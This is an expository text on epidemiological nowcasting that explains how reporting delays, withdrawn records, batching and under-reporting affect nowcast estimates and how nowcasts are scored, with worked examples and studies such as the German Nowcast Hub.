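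These checks find a problem only afterwards. In 2020 the CDC adjusted its provisional counts of deaths from all causes using delays measured in 2018 and 2019. *Estimation of delay-adjusted all-cause excess mortality in the USA* measured the delays again with data from the second half of 2020. On average, 61 per cent of deaths reached the records within ten days, but the share was much smaller in Connecticut, North Carolina, Puerto Rico and West Virginia, probably for administrative reasons. Delays also tended to be longer where the pandemic was worse, by about a week for every four or five additional reported COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people per week. Adjustments based on pre-pandemic delays would therefore have been least accurate in the places with the most deaths.

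## When reporting changes, reports are withdrawn or events are never reported

The nowcast of 90 admissions for day 5 depends on half of all reports arriving on the first evening. If only 30 per cent arrived that evening, the same 45 reports would mean 150 admissions, and if 75 per cent did, they would mean 60. One evening's count can determine only the product of the occurrence rate and the share reported, so a low first count can mean that fewer people fell ill or that the office was slower than usual.

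### Fewer admissions or slower reports

The next evening's reports usually settle the question. The table assumes that reports missing from the first evening arrive over the next two days in the usual ratio of three to two.

| Admissions on day 5 | Share reported at once | Reports on day 5 | Expected on day 6 | Expected on day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 75% | 45 | 9 | 6 |
| 90 | 50% | 45 | 27 | 18 |
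| 150 | 30% | 45 | 63 | 42 |

Under the Poisson model, 90 admissions would nearly always produce between 17 and 37 reports on day 6, and 150 admissions between 47 and 79, ranges that do not overlap. The day 6 count is weaker evidence if the office is still slow that day. If the odds of each waiting report being entered stay as low as they were on day 5, only about 41 of the 105 missing reports arrive, and the analyst may need to wait for day 7.

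Day 4's reports give some evidence on day 5 itself, as they did with the second clerk. A slow office would have entered about 20 of them instead of 30, so the 30 that arrived are evidence against a total of 150. But this check works only if the slowdown affects all waiting reports alike. If the wards were too busy on day 5 to fill in forms for new patients, day 4's forms could still have gone through at the normal speed.

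An analyst who cannot wait for later reports has to rely on how much admissions and reporting have varied in the past. Suppose a large region's first-evening count is 20 per cent below expectation, a gap too large to be chance. In the past, admissions have typically changed by about 10 per cent from day to day and the share reported by about 20 per cent. The variances are then in the ratio of one to four, so the best guess assigns a fifth of the gap, on a logarithmic scale, to admissions. This gives a fall of about 4 per cent in admissions and 16 per cent in the share reported. If the two past figures were swapped, the same count would imply a fall of 16 per cent in admissions. Both answers fit the first evening's reports equally well, so the analyst cannot use those reports to correct a mistaken prior.

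The share of deaths reported promptly can change within two weeks, as it did for COVID-19 deaths in English hospitals in April 2020. Stoner, Economou and Halliday (2020), in *A Powerful Modelling Framework for Nowcasting and Forecasting COVID-19 and Other Diseases*, estimated that in five of the seven regions the share recorded within two days rose from around 50 per cent on 8 April to around 70 per cent on 22 April. An analyst who still divided the two-day count by the old share on 22 April would have overestimated deaths by about 40 per cent, at a time when they were falling.

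A moving window adapts to such a change only after the old data have dropped out of it. The researchers tested this by making a nowcast for each of 20 days from 15 April. In London, same-day nowcasts from the NobBS package had an average bias of 25 deaths a day, which a 14-day window reduced only to 20. Their own model, which let the delays change smoothly over time, had a bias of 7.

Data from nearby places can help when the share of local events reported within a few days is unstable. *Bayesian imputation of COVID-19 positive test counts for nowcasting under reporting lag* (2021) found that the share of Manchester's positive tests reported within two or three days varied unpredictably in October and became steadier in November. For October, the researchers built a prior from the shares in surrounding districts. This helps if the districts share the cause of the delay, such as a laboratory,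 but the prior would miss a problem that only Manchester has.

News from the reporting office can be more useful than any of these. Suppose the computer fails on day 5 and no reports come in. The file still holds 50 reports for day 4 and 63 for day 3. An analyst who doesn't know of the failure divides day 4's 50 reports by 0.8, the usual share reported after one day, and gets 63. The analyst also treats day 3's 63 reports as final, because the maximum delay has passed. An analyst who knows of the failure can make the estimates as if it were still day 4, dividing 50 by 0.5 to get 100 for day 4 and 63 by 0.8 to get 79 for day 3. Day 3's true count is 80. This method gives sound estimates for days 3 and 4 but none for day 5.

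### Four episodes in Germany

*Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) compared the daily nowcasts of eight teams between November 2021 and April 2022. Seven teams assumed that the delay distribution stayed roughly constant. The eighth assumed that a roughly constant share of people who tested positive would go to hospital. Four episodes each violated one of these assumptions or the assumption that records are permanent.

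| Episode | What the models assumed | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Saxony, November 2021: overwhelmed hospitals | The usual share of reports arrives early | Too low |
| Bremen, January 2022: withdrawn records | A patient on record stays on record | Too high |
| Germany, April 2022: Easter weekend | The usual share of reports arrives early | Too low |
| Germany, January 2022: arrival of Omicron | The usual share of positive tests leads to hospital | Too high |

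In Saxony, the share of patients reported early dropped suddenly in mid-November, when hospitals were overwhelmed. Most of the models therefore underestimated the number of patients. Delays tend to lengthen when caseloads are high, so this kind of error is most likely during a surge, when an underestimate does the most harm. The organisers knew that the hospitals were in trouble and warned on their website that the nowcasts for Saxony were probably unreliable.

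Saxony reported slowly even in ordinary times. Over the whole study, less than half of its eventual count was on file on the first day, compared with more than three quarters of Bremen's. The government set its legal thresholds for restrictions at 3, 6 and 9 hospital patients per 100,000 people and applied them to the first published figure. A first figure of 3 would therefore have meant a final figure below 4 in Bremen and above 6 in Saxony.

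In Bremen, many patients disappeared from the records on 12 and 13 January 2022, presumably because someone had entered them by mistake. Nowcasts made on or before 11 January were well above the final figures because the models had counted these patients and added an allowance for late reports.

Over Easter 2022, offices reported far fewer patients than usual, and the combined nowcast for Germany on Tuesday 19 April was much too low. Analysts can prepare for a public holiday more easily than for an overwhelmed hospital because they know the date in advance. The gap still disrupted one model after reporting resumed. On 20 April its interval for Lower Saxony was extremely wide, probably because the fitting procedure had trouble with the rapidly changing delays. This distorted the mean of the teams' nowcasts but not the median.

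The Omicron error came from a change in the risk of hospitalisation, not from reporting delays. One model, ILM, estimated the number of hospital patients from positive tests. Suppose 4 per cent of people who test positive go to hospital, so 5,000 positive tests lead to 200 patients. If a milder variant halves the risk, the true number is 100, but a model fitted to the old risk still predicts 200. ILM was fitted to the latest 91 days of data, so it adjusted gradually as Omicron cases replaced Delta cases in that window. The other models did not have this upward bias, because they scaled up the number of hospital patients already reported.

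Relying on positive tests had the advantage of making ILM less dependent on how quickly hospitals reported. Wolffram and colleagues suggest that combining several data sources could make nowcasts less vulnerable to the failure of any one assumption. In Saxony, a rise in positive tests alongside a fall in hospital reports would at least have suggested that hospitalizations were not really falling.

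### Withdrawn reports

The multinomial model assigns each event permanently to one delay column, so it cannot represent removals like those in the cancer registries. Removals appear as negative cells when an analyst builds the triangle by subtracting one day's file from the next.

Suppose 20 of the 40 first-evening reports for day 3 were duplicates from a file sent twice. On day 5 the office deletes them, and 17 genuine late reports also arrive. The last cell of the row is 17 − 20 = −3, so the row is 40, 23, −3.

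baselinenowcast requires a triangle without negative cells, so it first redistributes them. RDocumentation's *preprocess_negative_values* describes the rule: the program sets the negative cell to zero and subtracts the amount from the next earlier delay, moving left until it has absorbed all of it. The row becomes 40, 20, 0. The total of 60 is right, but the delays are wrong, because the genuine reports arrived as 20, 23 and 17. Reporting now looks faster than it was, and the nowcast for day 5 is 84. If the office had marked which records were duplicates, the analyst could have removed them from the first evening, and the nowcast would have been 95.

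Insurers' payment triangles have negative cells because an insurer may sell a wrecked car for salvage or recover its costs from whoever caused the accident. *What Paid Triangles Identify about Reserve Uncertainty* (2026) excludes portfolios in which more than 5 per cent of the cells are negative and leaves the remaining negative cells out of the fit. This simple rule tends to raise the estimated reserve because it drops the largest repayments but keeps all the increases.

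Withdrawals also mean that the final count can be lower than the number of reports on file. Washington state first reported 43 influenza admissions for 7 October 2023, but the final figure was 4, according to *Flusion* (2024), a study of influenza forecasting. Any method that only adds an estimate of missing reports to the 43 on file gives the final figure a probability of zero, however wide its interval. Counting additions and removals separately, as the cancer registry model does, would avoid this. But a triangle made by subtracting daily totals shows only the net change, so a cell of 17 could be 17 new reports or 37 new reports and 20 deletions.

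### Weekdays and batches

Hospitals in England have fewer administrative staff at weekends, so they announce fewer deaths on those days. Suppose that 54 per cent of reports arrive on the first evening from Monday to Friday and 40 per cent at weekends, which averages 50 per cent over the week. With a steady 100 admissions a day, an analyst who uses the average gets a nowcast of 108 on each day from Monday to Friday and 80 on Saturday and Sunday. The error repeats every week, and more data won't remove it unless the model includes the day of the week.

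The German figures were seven-day totals, which reduces such errors but does not remove them. Nowcasts from a simple model without weekday effects tended to be too low on Mondays and were often too high on Fridays or Saturdays.

Weekends and public holidays affect every report still waiting, so the model needs to include the weekday of the report as well as the weekday of the event. The model in *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (2023) includes the weekday of the report. It also has a trend by date of symptom onset that can change direction once a week, which lets it follow gradual improvements in reporting.

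Batches are harder to model because they are irregular. If 100 reports arrive in ten files of ten, and each file has a 50% chance of arriving on the first evening, the average count that evening is 50. The standard deviation is 16, compared with 5 for independent reports, so a first count of 34 would be ordinary with batches.

A backlog reported all at once also distorts later nowcasts. It adds many reports with long delays to the triangle, which lowers the estimated share of events reported early. If the office has returned to its normal speed, the next nowcasts will be too high. An analyst can leave the backlog out when estimating the delays, but has to decide which reports belong to it.

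### Delays in conflict data

The armed conflict data that Razakason and colleagues studied included large batches of old events. On 28 January 2025, ACLED added 3,901 events from South Sudan, all from one source, that had taken place more than 40 weeks earlier. By comparison, the database listed 1,738 events there for all of 2023. Smaller batches covered Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The researchers removed the largest batches before analysing the delays, because these filled in historical records and would have made current reporting look far slower than it was.

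Their main dataset covered 52,793 events in Africa, more than half of which reached the database within two weeks. To find out what affected the delay, they modelled the probability that an event not yet on record would be added in a given week.

Reporting delay depended heavily on the type of event. Protests were added fastest, perhaps because organisers seek publicity. Battles and violence against civilians were added slowest once the model allowed for differences between countries. In the raw data, however, battles were added about as quickly as protests, and explosions were added slowly for the first ten weeks. Both results can be right if battles are concentrated in countries whose events reach ACLED quickly. In that case, a nowcaster who classified events by type alone would have the wrong delay for battles in most countries.

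Compared with closed autocracies, which hold no meaningful elections, the weekly reporting rate was about 19 per cent higher in democracies and about 19 per cent lower in electoral autocracies, where elections take place but are not free and fair. Internet access was associated with a 5 per cent higher rate. National income made almost no difference once the model included these factors. Deadlier conflicts reached the database sooner.

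Reporting delays differed greatly between Sudan and Cameroon. In Sudan, events were most likely to be added in the first five weeks. The probability then fell until about week 15 and rose again. In Cameroon, few events were added early, and the probability peaked at about week 13. Distance from the capital had no visible effect in Sudan. In Cameroon, events near the capital and in remote areas were added sooner than those in between. Using a single delay distribution for Africa would therefore produce far too few events for Cameroon's latest weeks.

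A change in the mix of events can cause errors even if each type of event is reported as quickly as before, as with a motor insurer's mix of personal and commercial claims. Suppose ACLED lists 60 per cent of protests and 30 per cent of battles within a week. If there are equal numbers of each, it lists 45 per cent of all events within a week. If war breaks out and battles make up four fifths of events, that share drops to 36 per cent. An analyst who still divides by 0.45 will underestimate the total number of events by a fifth.

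Razakason and colleagues unexpectedly found that events took longer to appear in the database in countries where journalists censor themselves less. They suggest that heavy self-censorship may suppress reports of some events altogether, so that only events that are easy to report reach the database, and these arrive quickly. If so, short delays in countries with heavy self-censorship are a sign of poor coverage.

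### Events that never reach the records

Waiting a day or two can show whether day 5 had 90 admissions or 150, but not how many patients the records will never include, because late reports come only from admissions that do get reported. Suppose 125 people entered hospital on day 1 but only 80 per cent of admissions are ever reported. The expected total is then 125 × 0.8 = 100 reports, and multiplying by the delay probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 50, 30 and 20 at the three delays. These are the same as for 100 admissions that are all eventually reported, so the observed counts of 48, 34 and 18 have the same likelihood in both cases.

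Stoner and Economou show how to add under-reporting to a nowcasting model. They treat the eventual reported count as a binomial sample from an unknown true count, which requires an informative prior for at least one quantity, such as the overall share of events recorded. If the prior puts that share between 70 and 90 per cent, day 1 had between 111 and 143 admissions, and more late reports will not narrow this range.

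A second register can narrow the uncertainty. Suppose an ambulance service's log lists 200 of the patients admitted on days 1 to 3, and 150 of them appear among the 300 on file. The file then contains three quarters of the patients in the log. If it also contains three quarters of all patients admitted on those days, the true number is 300 / 0.75 = 400. Statisticians call this method capture–recapture because biologists use it to count animals by marking some and seeing how many they catch again.

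The calculation assumes that being in one register does not affect the chance of being in the other. If both tend to include the same patients, such as the most seriously ill, they overlap too much and the estimate is too low. If they tend to cover different people, it is too high. For example, Razakason and colleagues discuss event lists from Guatemala's conflict between 1977 and 1995. Newspapers concentrated on accessible urban areas, interviews with witnesses mostly recorded rural violence, and human rights groups emphasised events with many victims, so matching newspapers with interviews alone would probably overstate the total.

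Deaths provide another check, because almost every death in a rich country is registered, even if the recorded cause is wrong. **Excess mortality** is the number of deaths from all causes minus the number expected in normal times. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it exceeded the number of deaths attributed to the disease in many countries. But Fihel, Janicka and colleagues (2024), in *Unrecognised COVID-19 deaths in central Europe*, point out that the gap can also include deaths caused by overwhelmed hospitals or by the social and economic effects of lockdowns. According to the University of Pennsylvania, a study led from there and Boston University found that in most US counties, excess deaths attributed to other natural causes rose in the same month as reported COVID-19 deaths or the month before. This would be expected if many of them were unrecognised COVID-19 deaths.

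Excess mortality also depends on how many deaths were expected. CIDRAP's *Early official COVID death tolls may have undercounted by 19%* cites three earlier estimates that excess deaths in the United States in 2020 exceeded reported COVID-19 deaths by 14, 28 and 38 per cent.

In the study that CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota research centre, was reporting, Mathew Kiang of Stanford University and colleagues took a different approach, which relied on American hospitals testing nearly all their patients. Scientific American's *COVID probably killed 150,000 more people in its first two years* explains that they trained a machine-learning model on the records of people who died in hospital to recognise deaths from COVID-19, then applied it to deaths elsewhere, where tests were less common. The data covered about 5.7 million records of adults aged 25 and over who died between March 2020 and December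 2021.

The model estimated 995,787 COVID-19 deaths, which is 155,536 (19 per cent) more than the 840,251 in the official records. About 111,000 of the uncounted deaths occurred at home, where the estimate was 160 per cent above the official figure. These people all had death certificates, but the certificates gave a cause other than COVID-19, so a nowcast of COVID-19 deaths would never have included them. The cause given was often dementia, heart disease or diabetes, according to Boston University's *New Estimates of Uncounted COVID-19 Deaths Reveal Critical Gaps*.

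The estimate assumes that a person's record is related to COVID-19 in the same way for deaths at home as for deaths in hospital. That may be wrong, because the people who died at home were not a random sample, and a coroner who never examined the body may have filled in the certificate. The published uncertainty interval, from 990,313 to 1,001,363, is about half a per cent either way, which is too narrow to allow for much error in this assumption. The CDC's excess mortality estimates give better support because they are of similar size and do not rely on the hospital records in this way.

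The share of deaths recorded also changed over time, which distorts trends as well as totals. Estimated deaths were 49 per cent above the official count in the worst month of the first wave and 19 per cent above it in the worst month of the second. If equal numbers of people had died in those two months, the official count would have been 25 per cent higher for the later month.

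## Scoring nowcasts against the later count

The last reports for day 5 of the triangle arrive on day 7, and the office can then check its nowcast of 90 admissions. Suppose the final count is 96. The miss of 6 is within the standard error of about 10, but a poor method is sometimes this close too. To judge the method, an analyst needs many such comparisons and a score that accounts for the nowcast's range as well as its central figure.

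### Calibration and sharpness

A method is **calibrated** if events happen as often as its probabilities imply. The usual check is **interval coverage**, the share of prediction intervals that contain the later count. The 95 per cent intervals should contain it about 95 times in 100, and the 50 per cent intervals about half the time. If the 95 per cent intervals contain it only 70 times in 100, they are too narrow and the method is overconfident.

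An analyst can achieve good coverage while knowing almost nothing about the count. If the count is always below a million, giving a range of zero to a million on 19 days out of 20 and one million to two million on the twentieth yields exactly 95 per cent coverage. These ranges are useless because they lack **sharpness**, which is how tightly a nowcast concentrates its probability. A good nowcast is as sharp as it can be while staying calibrated.

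Coverage is also hard to interpret when counts are small. Suppose a count follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, and the analyst knows this. The 50 per cent interval, from the lower quartile to the upper, runs from 0 to 2, yet it contains the count 92 per cent of the time. The analyst's distribution is correct, and coverage exceeds 50 per cent only because counts are whole numbers. Wolffram (2025), in *Collaborative Disease Forecasting in Real-Time*, recommends plotting two figures for each quantile, the share of counts below it and the share at or below it. If the quantile is right, its nominal level lies between the two. Here, 74 per cent of counts fall below the upper quartile and 92 per cent at or below it, so its nominal level of 75 per cent lies between them.

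### The weighted interval score

The interval score combines calibration and sharpness in one number, and lower is better. Take an interval from l to u that should contain the count with probability 1 − α. Its score is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the count falls outside:

(u − l) + (2/α) × distance from the count to the nearer end

For a 95 per cent interval, α is 0.05, so the penalty is 40 points for each admission by which the later count falls outside the interval. For a 50 per cent interval, the penalty is 4 points per admission.

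With these multipliers, analysts get the best expected score by giving the interval they believe. Raising the upper end of a 95 per cent interval by one admission adds 1 point for width and removes 40 points if the count lies above it. The change improves the expected score only if the analyst puts the chance of such a high count above 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent. The best upper end therefore leaves 2.5 per cent of the analyst's own probability above it, as the upper end of a 95 per cent interval should. A score is **proper** if nobody can expect to improve it by reporting a distribution they do not believe.

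The **weighted interval score** (WIS) combines several intervals with the median. If y is the later count, m the median, and IS₁ to IS_K the scores of K intervals, then

WIS = (|y − m| + α₁ × IS₁ + … + α_K × IS_K) / (2K + 1)

*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) sets out the score and shows that it is proper. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasting from wastewater, calls the score the de facto standard for probabilistic forecasts in epidemiology.

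The next table scores three nowcasts for day 5, each with a 50 and a 95 per cent interval, against the final count of 96.

| Median | 50% interval | 95% interval | Error of the median | 0.5 × score of 50% interval | 0.05 × score of 95% interval | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 84–97 | 70–112 | 6 | 6.5 | 2.1 | 2.92 |
| 90 | 89–91 | 87–93 | 6 | 11 | 6.3 | 4.66 |
| 45 | 45–45 | 45–45 | 51 | 102 | 102 | 51 |

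In the first row both intervals contain 96, so their scores are just their widths, 13 and 42. In the second row the 50 per cent interval has a width of 2 and misses 96 by 5, so its score is 2 + 4 × 5 = 22. The 95 per cent interval has a width of 6 and misses by 3, so it scores 6 + 40 × 3 = 126. The two nowcasts have the same median, and the second scores worse only because its intervals are too narrow.

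The third row is the uncorrected count. When a nowcast gives only a single number, the WIS equals the absolute error, so analysts can compare single figures and full distributions on one scale. They often divide a method's average WIS by that of a simple baseline to get a **relative WIS**. For this one day, the first nowcast's relative WIS against the uncorrected count is 2.92 / 51, or about 0.06.

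A single day's score cannot show whether a narrow interval was justified. If the final count had been 90, the overconfident nowcast would have scored 0.26 and the more cautious one 1.72. Determining which method is better requires averaging their scores over many days.

An average WIS depends mostly on the places and groups with the highest counts, because the score is in the units of the count. A 10 per cent error adds ten times as much to the score for a count of 1,000 as for a count of 100. In the German COVID-19 data that Johnson and colleagues used to test their package baselinenowcast, the average WIS ranged from 4 for children under five to 46 for people aged 60 to 79. They suggest that scoring the logarithms of the counts would capture relative errors better.

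### Overconfidence and the logarithmic score

The WIS penalises intervals that are somewhat too narrow only lightly. Suppose a method's errors follow a normal distribution and the analyst makes every interval half as wide as it should be. The 95 per cent intervals then contain the count only 67 per cent of the time, but the expected score rises by only about 8 per cent. The 8 per cent figure is for the continuous ranked probability score, which the WIS approaches as the number of intervals grows.

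The **logarithmic score** reacts more strongly. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the nowcast gave to the actual count. In the same example it rises by 0.81, meaning the actual count typically got less than half the probability it should have had. The score requires a probability for every possible count, so it can't be computed when forecasters submit only a few quantiles.

Höhle and an der Heiden compared nowcasts of the 2011 *E. coli* outbreak using the logarithmic score and the ranked probability score. Their model that corrected for truncation had an average logarithmic score of 2.02, and the model that ignored truncation had an average of 2.28. These averages correspond to typical probabilities of 13 and 10 per cent for the true count. The two models had almost equal ranked probability scores.

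Two methods had an infinite logarithmic score. Lawless's method did because it predicted zero with certainty on days without reports. The hierarchical model did too, although it had the best ranked probability score of all. The researchers estimated its probability for each count as the share of 30,000 simulated outcomes that equalled that count. Sometimes no simulated outcome equalled the true count, so its estimated probability was zero. Even giving equal probability to every count up to 300 scored better, with an average of 5.69.

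The infinite score therefore reflected a real fault in Lawless's method, but the hierarchical model's infinite score came from how the researchers tabulated the results. The logarithmic score also gives no credit for near misses. A nowcast that puts all its probability on 23 cases when there were 24 scores as badly as one that puts it all on 3.

### The German Nowcast Hub

Most published tests of nowcasting methods use old data and are run by researchers who already know how the epidemic went. Wolffram and colleagues set up the German Nowcast Hub to compare methods before the final counts were known. Six academic groups, the Robert Koch Institute and the data team of the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* each ran one model. Every day from 22 November 2021 to 29 April 2022, the Hub collected their nowcasts of seven-day totals of COVID-19 hospital patients for that day and the previous 28. The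 nowcasts covered Germany as a whole, its states and its age groups, although two teams left out either the states or the age groups. Each nowcast consisted of a median and 50, 80 and 95 per cent intervals.

The organisers registered the study's plan publicly on 23 November 2021. In it, they named the scores and the date of the final data, 8 August 2022, so they could not later choose whichever made a favoured model look best. They also planned to include a baseline, but only later agreed to use the uncorrected count on file.

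For the current day, that baseline was the figure the government compared with its legal thresholds for restrictions, and it contained only 50 to 60 per cent of the patients eventually recorded. The organisers concede that an uncorrected figure is simple and unambiguous, and that a statistical model with many adjustable settings would be hard to write into law. For every other purpose they recommend nowcasts, because first figures varied so much in completeness, as in Bremen and Saxony.

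Averaged over all 29 days, most models had a WIS about 80 per cent below the baseline's. The best was ILM, the model that estimated hospital patients from positive tests, with a WIS about 90 per cent below the baseline's. It was especially good for days at least a week in the past, while an average of all the models did best for the latest days.

The intervals were less successful. ILM's intervals contained the final count about as often as they should have, except over the most recent ten days, when they did so moderately less often. KIT, a simple chain-ladder model, had realistic intervals for the latest few days but too narrow ones further back. The other six models' intervals were too narrow throughout, and some models' intervals for dates 28 days before the nowcast contained hardly any of the final counts.

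Nowcasts for older days had the worst coverage, even though more of their reports were in, probably because most teams ignored reports with delays of more than about 40 days. Suppose a day eventually has 1,000 patients. About 850 would typically be on file after 14 days, but more than 30 would still be missing after 70. For a day two weeks ago, a model that stops at 40 days leaves out more than 30 of the 150 patients it should add, at least a fifth. For the current day, the same 30 patients are a small part of the 400 to 500 still missing, and the interval is wide enough to cover the error.

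ILM and KIT also differed from most other models by basing their intervals on the errors of their own past nowcasts, as baselinenowcast does. KIT's medians were less accurate than most, probably because it did not account for weekday effects, but its WIS was competitive because its intervals were realistic. It had the best average score for the states, by a narrow margin.

### Changing the models afterwards

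Four teams later reran their models with one feature changed, which helps to separate the causes.

| Model | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| KIT | Maximum delay of 80 days instead of 40, with more past data | Better, and close to ILM's original score for age groups |
| LMU | Intervals based on past errors | Better, but intervals still too narrow |
| RKI | Errors in different groups treated as strongly correlated, not independent | Better, but intervals still too narrow |
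| ILM | Maximum delay of 42 days instead of 84 | Slightly worse for Germany, almost unchanged for age groups |

The change to the RKI model corrects the easy mistake of assuming that errors in the state nowcasts are independent. Suppose an analyst adds up nowcasts for 16 states, each with a standard error of 10. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard error of the total is 10 × √16 = 40. But if a public holiday delays reports everywhere, all 16 nowcasts are too low, and the standard error of the total could be as high as 160.

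Shortening ILM's maximum delay made its nowcasts too low overall, whereas the original nowcasts had been slightly too high. This suggests that the long maximum delay only partly explained the model's success. The model also tended to overestimate how many patients would be reported within its maximum delay. Because even 84 days was somewhat too short, the two errors partly cancelled.

### Which later count is final?

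The organisers had assumed that the counts would be stable by 8 August 2022, but they were still rising. The fixed date also gave reports unequal time to arrive, with 259 days for 22 November 2021 and only 100 for 29 April 2022, the date of the last nowcast.

The researchers scored the same nowcasts against a series of data versions to see how much the date mattered. Every model except ILM scored worse with each later version, because their nowcasts were already too low and the count kept growing. ILM's scores improved at first and then levelled off, so its lead widened. For the most recent week, ILM had been slightly behind the average of all the models, but it moved ahead when the version was late enough.

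They then changed the target to the number of patients reported within 40 days, which matched what most teams had been estimating. The teams' scores and coverage improved, and the average of all the models clearly performed best. The version of ILM with a 42-day limit did about as well as the other individual models, and its estimates tended to be too high.

A ranking can therefore depend on whether the target is the count reported by a deadline or within a maximum delay. Wolffram and colleagues concluded that a fixed maximum delay would have been better. It would have given the modellers a clearer task and spared them from choosing the maximum themselves. It also makes medical sense, because the longest delays are probably for people who entered hospital long after their positive test, often for some other illness.

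### Averaging several models

A nowcast that combines several models is called an **ensemble**. The Hub's main ensemble took the mean of the models' quantiles. If one model gives a 50 per cent interval of 84 to 97 and another gives 89 to 91, the ensemble's interval is 86.5 to 94.

This ensemble had the best WIS for the current day and the previous three for Germany as a whole, and for the current day and the previous eleven for the states. It was almost never among the worst models for any place or age group, and it was available on more days than almost any single model. Newspapers and broadcasters showed the Hub's nowcasts but mostly preferred individual models with a peer-reviewed publication, although the study's two best performers, the ensemble and ILM, had no such publication.

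Averaging cannot remove an error that most models share. Most of the Hub's models cut delays off too early, so their average was too low as well. Giving ILM more weight would have helped, but nobody could be sure of that at the time.

Amaral, Wolffram and colleagues (2025), in *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts*, tried to improve the same nowcasts, using the target of reports within 40 days. They first corrected each model separately, multiplying the estimated missing part of each quantile by a factor learned from past errors and leaving the reports already on file unchanged. For day 5, the overconfident interval of 87 to 93 implies 42 to 48 missing reports. Multiplying the lower figure by 0.7 and the upper by 1.3 would widen the interval to between 74 and 107. Such corrections improved the scores and coverage of almost every model, but the corrected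 models still did not beat the plain average of the uncorrected ones.

The simplest way to weight the models by past performance gives a model with half the average score of another twice the weight. This did slightly better than equal weights, but the difference was too small to matter. A more flexible scheme, with extra parameters fitted to past data, did worse for Germany as a whole. Averaging only the best three or four models did nearly as well as averaging all eight and would take less work.

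Forecasters in other fields have often found the same thing, and call it the "forecast combination puzzle". The usual explanation is that weights estimated from limited data are unreliable. If the ideal weights are close to equal, the errors in estimating them outweigh the benefit of weighting. The German evaluation covered only 81 days, and the researchers could train on at most 90 days of earlier nowcasts. Correcting the models before averaging them also made the ensemble worse, perhaps because the corrected models were more alike.

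Coverage improved consistently under the weighting schemes even where the WIS did not. The researchers suggest this may be partly because the WIS penalizes overconfidence only lightly.

### An error in the simple model

Johnson and colleagues based baselinenowcast on the Hub's KIT model and expected the two programs to give almost identical results. The results differed because a mistake in the KIT code affected the estimated spread of the errors. Correcting the mistake reduced the average WIS to 0.88 of its original value for Germany as a whole and 0.91 for the age groups. The simple model had been competitive in the Hub despite the mistake, and would have ranked higher without it.

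A real-time comparison tests a team's software and settings as well as its statistical method, so it is useful to a health office choosing a system to run but is weaker evidence about which method is best.

The researchers then tested variations on the method on the German age-group data. The target was again the number of reports within 40 days. Scores are relative to the default settings, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

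| Variation | Relative WIS |
|---|---|
| Separate estimates for each weekday | 0.93 |
| Twice as much past data | 0.94 |
| Complete rows of the triangle only | 1.04 |
| Half as much past data | 1.08 |
| Delays and errors borrowed from all age groups together | 1.14 |

Borrowing the national delays made the nowcasts worse overall and more than doubled the WIS for children under five. Reports for these children had an average delay of 3.7 days, compared with 5.9 for people aged 35 to 59. With the slower national delays, the model overestimated how many of the children's reports were still missing, so its nowcasts were too high. Separate estimates for each weekday improved the nowcasts most for people over 80 but made them worse for children under 15, whose counts were small.

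### Norovirus in England

Weekday estimates did not help in the second dataset, English laboratory reports of the stomach bug norovirus. *An application of nowcasting methods* (Mellor, Tang and colleagues, 2025) had already used these reports to compare several models over the winter of 2023–24. Each model estimated daily cases for the week ending on a Sunday, when about a fifth of that week's cases had yet to be reported. Official reports leave out the latest week to avoid this problem.

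| Method | Mean WIS | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day of the previous week | 7.73 | 7% | 7% |
| Forecast that ignores the latest week's reports | 4.57 | 53% | 90% |
| The same, plus symptoms entered on a health advice website | 10.28 | 35% | 72% |
| epinowcast | 3.03 | 64% | 88% |
| Generalised additive model | 2.29 | 57% | 89% |
| Average of the plain forecast, epinowcast and the additive model | 2.64 | 60% | 96% |

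The plain forecast had the best coverage but twice the WIS of the additive model. Its intervals were wide because it did not use the four fifths of cases already reported. Using symptom data from the website made the forecast worse than repeating the previous week's figure, possibly because other winter illnesses cause similar symptoms.

In the week ending 14 January 2024, unusually few partial reports had arrived. epinowcast and the additive model treated the shortfall as a fall in cases and gave estimates that were too low. The plain forecast did not use those reports and was unaffected. The ensemble had a smaller error than the two nowcasting models that week, but it did not beat the additive model over the winter.

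Johnson and colleagues added their chain-ladder method to this comparison as the baseline. The additive model's relative WIS was 0.65, meaning its error was 35 per cent lower than the chain ladder's. Epinowcast scored 0.89, and repeating the previous week's value scored 2.29. Mellor and colleagues' figures give the additive model a 70 per cent cut in error against the previous week's value. A weak baseline makes any model look impressive and hides where good models differ. The stronger baseline showed that the additive model's advantage came mainly on the latest day, while the chain ladder did about as well for the first four days of the week.

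Fitting each weekday separately raised the WIS of baselinenowcast to 1.26 times the default with about 56 weeks of data and 1.51 times with 11 weeks. Splitting the data by weekday leaves a seventh of the reports for each estimate, so the analyst has to use older data, and norovirus delays seem to have changed over the winter. The weekday differences were also smaller than the researchers had expected. The additive model includes the weekday as one term in a regression, so it can still use every day's reports.

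### Scoring variant shares

Each week, teams in the American variant project estimate the share of COVID-19 infections in each state that belongs to each variant, instead of a count. Laboratories sequence only a small sample of infections and often publish the results weeks later. If a state eventually has three sequences for a day, a variant's observed share can only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1, however accurate the forecast.

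*Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* describes how the organisers score teams' estimates of variant shares. They wait 90 days and count the sequences a state has produced. They then simulate the variant counts that a team's estimated shares would give in a sample of that size, and compare them with the actual counts using the energy score, a proper score for several related counts at once.

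The organisers also leave out any day for which a state already had sequences when the teams made their estimates. Suppose two of the three sequences on file belong to variant A, but a team believes that A causes 40 per cent of infections. Those three sequences will be part of the final sample, so the team could improve its score by moving its estimate towards two thirds. The exclusion removes this incentive and affected only about a tenth of the days. The problem doesn't arise with the triangle, because its 45 reports for day 5 are part of the number that the nowcast estimates.

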